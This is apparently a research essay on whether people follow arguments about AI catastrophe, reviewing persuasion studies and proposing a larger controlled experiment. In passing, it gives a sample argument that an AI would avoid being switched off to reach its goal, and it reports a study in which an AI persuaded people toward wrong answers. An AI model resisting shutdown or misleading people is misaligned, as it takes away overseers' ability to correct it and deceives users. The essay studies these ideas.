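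The opposing view is that people should "take ideas seriously", by which rationalists mean acting on the conclusion of a good argument, not just admiring it. Its supporters point out that the outside view works badly for things that have never happened. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard worked out from theory that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and nine years later physicists had one running in Chicago. Anyone who waited for a demonstration would have been too late to influence much of what followed.

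Neither example settles the question, because famous successes and failures are both easy to find. Settling it would require knowing how often arguments of this kind turn out to be right, including the many forgotten ones, and no one has a good count. How much to trust such arguments may also depend on the person. Alexander says he still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and is wary mainly of carefully built arguments in fields he knows little about. On that view, an AI researcher could reasonably trust an argument about AI more than a historian could, although researchers who found the argument convincing may also have been more likely to enter the field.

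Someone with a low c can still care about the risk. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4% might strongly support the CAIS statement, for the same reason as the earlier respondent who put the chance of extinction at 2%.

### Open-minded people on both sides

The actively open-minded thinking scale doesn't favour either position. Both sides can agree that people should revise their beliefs when they get new evidence, but they disagree about whether an argument they can't fault counts as strong evidence. Someone with a low c may have reached that position by looking honestly at how often persuasive arguments had misled them.

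One statement in the seven-statement version does lean towards argument-following. It says that letting an opposing argument convince you shows good character, and a person who distrusts persuasive arguments might disagree. But this would hardly affect their score. If they completely reject that statement and give the most open-minded answer to the other six, on a scale from 1 to 7, they get:

(6 × 7 + 1) / 7 = 6.1

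That is higher than the average of 5.91 among the tournament forecasters. The other two measures are no better at detecting trust in arguments. Need for cognition measures enjoyment of thinking, and a person can enjoy working through the case for AI catastrophe without believing any of it. The CRT problems all have a provably correct answer, so someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't have to decide whether to believe it.

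Researchers could measure trust in arguments more directly. They could ask people for the probability of each step, then for an outside-view rate, and finally for an overall estimate. Rearranging the formula gives:

c = (belief - outside-view rate) / (product of the steps - outside-view rate)

Someone whose probabilities for the steps multiply to 33%, whose outside-view rate is 0.1% and whose overall estimate is 5% would have a c of about 0.15. This method would work badly if people adjusted their probabilities for the steps to fit an answer they had already chosen, so it would be better to ask about the steps and the overall estimate on different days.

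Researchers should also ask the same people about unusual arguments unrelated to AI, such as the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation or that insect suffering matters more than human suffering. If those who trust one such argument tend to trust the others, argument-following is a general trait, and researchers could test whether it predicts concern about AI better than the three existing measures. If not, a person's c for AI catastrophe may mostly reflect what they already think about AI. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms* used the CRT, both questionnaires and a belief-bias test across three studies, so adding a few such questions to a similar survey would not be difficult.

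## Experiments on how people respond to arguments about AI risk

A researcher can test whether arguments change someone's beliefs by giving them an argument and measuring their belief before and after. For example, someone might put the chance of extinction at 2%, read the case for AI risk, and then say 10%. This is more direct than a questionnaire, because people who say that beliefs should change with the evidence may seldom change their own. If the researcher randomly assigns who reads the case, any average difference between readers and non-readers beyond chance is due to the reading.

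When people raise their estimate of AI risk after reading an argument, the reasoning may not be the cause. Some people give the answer they think the researcher hopes for, which psychologists call compliance. Others are frightened by a vivid story or trust the writer. Any of them could raise their estimate from 2% to 10% without following the argument.

In a pilot study by Wilson, reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people each read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% then said the text had made them more concerned. Compliance is a serious problem here, because participants may have given the answer they thought Wilson wanted, and 20 of them were volunteers from among his friends and family. Wilson had no comparison group and hadn't asked about participants' concern beforehand. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", so people answering at random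 would have chosen one of them 60% of the time.

In a study from April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. It rose least after the two items from Fox News, the outlet the fewest participants trusted. Trust may have played a part, but the items also differed in content and every participant saw one, so the study can't separate the effect of trust from that of the arguments.

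Bad reasoning can also persuade people. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants were not told which answers were correct, an AI that had consistently argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had consistently argued for correct answers. An experiment on whether people follow arguments therefore needs to include weak arguments as well as strong ones.

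### Essays and short arguments

In 2016 Scott Alexander asked roughly 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, which he assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four made the case for AI risk, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, was a placebo. According to his post *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

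The placebo group makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after survey. Part of the effect could still come from participants giving the answers they thought were wanted, because most could tell whether their essay was about AI. One reader suggested that some had agreed out of politeness, and wondered whether a less beloved host would get the same result. The effect lasted, which is slight evidence against politeness, but participants may have remembered which essay they had read.

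Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. The average rating for whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating for whether it would then defeat humans rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays stressed different steps, so readers who followed the reasoning should have changed their ratings most on the steps their essay covered. Alexander found little sign of this. He suggested that people who became more worried overall may have raised their answers at every step, though the data were too noisy to be sure.

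Short arguments had a smaller effect on the general public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or something close to it, read one short argument, and answered again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

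The pollsters introduced one of the eleven texts, a decoy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although only two texts did less to raise their estimates of the risk. If people can't distinguish an argument about extinction from a remark about music, their ratings are weak evidence of whether they follow arguments.

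Counterarguments had a large effect. In the first, smaller poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Those who lowered their estimates may have found the objections convincing, or just seeing a list of objections may have made the argument look doubtful.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, 87 of whom continued past the reading. He randomly assigned them to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

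Field's sample, about 22 people per text, was too small to show that the warnings had no effect. If answers before and after correlated at .80, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about half a point on its five-point scale. It could easily have missed a shift half that size.

The result bears on Field's explanation for scepticism. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and he suggests that unfamiliarity may cause some of their doubt. If so, a clear explanation should have raised concern. But the readings took less than five minutes, and one of the three warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was mostly about other technologies.

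### Headlines and a public talk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports by far the largest experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short lead text. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a comparison group saw none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

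These experiments used random assignment and large samples, so they are good evidence that news coverage affects what people say about AI. But a headline reports that somebody is worried and gives few or no reasons. The experiments therefore provide a useful baseline for the other studies, because they show how much people's answers change when they have hardly any argument to follow.

The Harvard talk offered much more argument. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience for most of an hour. Kestin and Soares matched before-and-after answers from 89 people. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered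 it and 54 gave the same answer.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. This is consistent with people following the arguments, since newcomers had more to learn, but newcomers may also defer more to a confident speaker.

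The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the event. The audience had chosen to attend, heard the case from its author, and answered the second survey in a room full of people who had just heard it too. Soares was also one of the two researchers. They could have isolated the argument's effect by having half of the people who signed up hear a talk on another subject instead.

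The next table compares the changes, expressed as a share of each scale's full range.

| Study | Material | Comparison group | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Text about AI and music | 1.3 percentage points | 1% |
| Slate Star Codex | One long essay | Unrelated essay | 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 | 6% |
| Kestin and Soares | Talk and discussion | None | 6 percentage points | 6% |
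| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | No headlines | 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 6% to 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One news item | None | 0.7 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 | 7% to 15% |

The questions and participants differed too much across these studies for a close comparison, but headlines changed people's views about as much as long essays or an hour of discussion did. Much of the change may therefore have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

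### Thinking style and persuasion on other subjects

None of these studies reports scores for cognitive reflection, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking, and no other experiment on AI risk arguments appears to have measured them. The closest evidence comes from research on other subjects.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In their first experiment, participants discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and their belief fell by an average of 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This suggests that most of the effect came from the content of the argument. The effect was slightly larger among people who trusted AI more, but people with low trust in AI still changed their minds.

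The researchers also measured actively open-minded thinking in 623 people from an earlier experiment. The effect of the conversation was about 12 points among people one standard deviation below average in open-mindedness and about 20 points among those one standard deviation above. This is what we'd expect if the scale measures a willingness to follow arguments, but the evidence is weak. The difference is significant by one statistical test, but by another the data fit almost equally well with no difference. Participants filled in the scale about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led some to describe themselves as more open-minded. The conversation also argued against an unusual belief, and people may respond differently to the case for AI catastrophe, which argues for one.

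Need for cognition seemed to have the opposite effect. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on it were best at resisting an adviser's persuasion. A future experiment on AI risk should therefore analyse the scales separately.

### A study that could decide the matter

A better experiment would first give participants the CRT and CRT-2, the need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking questionnaires, a short maths test, and a syllogism task that includes valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. They would also answer several questions about AI catastrophe. A week later, the researchers would randomly assign them to one of five groups. Four would read an argument, and the fifth would read something unrelated. The table gives simplified examples of the arguments.

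| | For catastrophe | Against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't reach the goal afterwards. | Companies will see dangerous behaviour in weaker systems first, and can learn to correct it before they build stronger ones. |
| Weak | Computers beat everyone at chess, so they will soon beat everyone at war. | No machine has ever wiped out humanity, so none ever will. |

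The researchers shouldn't decide alone which arguments are strong. They could ask AI sceptics and worried specialists to rate a larger set of arguments, and keep only the pairs that both sides rank the same way. They should then test the texts on ordinary readers to check that the contrast between strong and weak arguments is wider than in Charles Ebersole's first replication.

Comparing strong with weak arguments removes much of the influence of compliance and trust. Suppose that a strong argument moves people 5 points through its reasoning and a weak one moves them 1 point, while compliance adds 3 points to each:

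(5 + 3) - (1 + 3) = 4

The 3 points cancel out only if both texts produce equal compliance, so the texts should have the same length and tone, and no named author. Controlling for fear takes more care, because a stronger argument for catastrophe may also be more frightening. The arguments against catastrophe help here, because people don't accept those out of fear.

After reading the argument, participants would rate it and answer the questions about catastrophe again. If a scale predicts the ratings but not the changes in belief, it measures how well people judge arguments, not whether they revise their beliefs in response.

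The researchers would repeat the questions about a month later. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) notes that Haugtvedt and Petty found that need for cognition affects how long changes in attitude last, so two groups whose attitudes change equally at first could differ by then. The group that reads no argument is essential because opinion can also shift for reasons unrelated to the essays. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged within a week in September. Researchers who ran the follow-up that week without a comparison group would have credited the increase to the essays.

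### What each prediction expects

The next table shows how high scorers on a scale should differ from low scorers under each rival prediction. "Gap" means how much further a strong argument moves people towards its conclusion than a weak one does.

| High scorers... | Arguments for catastrophe | Arguments against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Follow good arguments wherever they lead | Larger gap | Larger gap |
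| Distrust speculative conclusions | Less movement, even after strong arguments | No less movement |
| Defend what they already believe | More movement if already worried | More movement if already sceptical |
| Respond like everyone else | Same gap | Same gap |

The first row would not show whether a scale measures argument-following or only analytic skill. The researchers would test this by comparing people with equal scores on the syllogism and maths tests. If the larger gap disappears, the scale was probably measuring analytic skill, but if it remains, the scale measures something more.

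Even then, reflective people wouldn't necessarily be more worried about AI in everyday life. If good arguments on either side persuade them, their views will depend on which arguments they encounter. Thinking style may also affect whether they encounter any. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot shifted views on an economic policy by 0.36 standard deviations. A chatbot that argued its case only when the subject came up shifted them by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, probably in part because the subject seldom came up. An experiment that makes everyone read an argument can't show whether need for cognition affects who chooses to read one. The researchers could add a sixth group whose members choose whether to read an argument.

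### Why the study would need thousands of people

A sample of about 780 people gives 80% power to detect a correlation of .10, but is usually too small to detect an interaction between a scale and an argument's strength. Each argument goes to only half of the sample, which doubles the variance of each correlation. Subtracting one correlation from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference of .10 therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting a single correlation of .10.

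| Correlation between scale and movement, strong argument | Same correlation, weak argument | People needed in the two groups together |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | -.10 | About 780 |
| .10 | 0 | About 3,100 |
| .10 | .05 | About 12,400 |

The top row shows the easiest case, where high scorers change their views more than others after a strong argument and less after a weak one. The bottom row is harder because high scorers change their views more than others after both, and the gap is only slightly larger when the argument is strong.

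Testing whether the pattern differs between arguments for and against catastrophe takes more people still. If the two correlations differ by .10 for one direction and not at all for the other, the four groups together need about 12,500 people. The questions asked in the first session would reduce that number. If people's beliefs before and after reading correlate at .70, taking the first answers into account removes about half of the random variation:

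1 - .70² = .51

About 6,400 people would then be enough, but all of them would have to return for the follow-up a month later. In Alexander's experiment, by one reader's count, only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 9,800 people, or about 12,300 including the group that reads no argument. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly that many across their three experiments.
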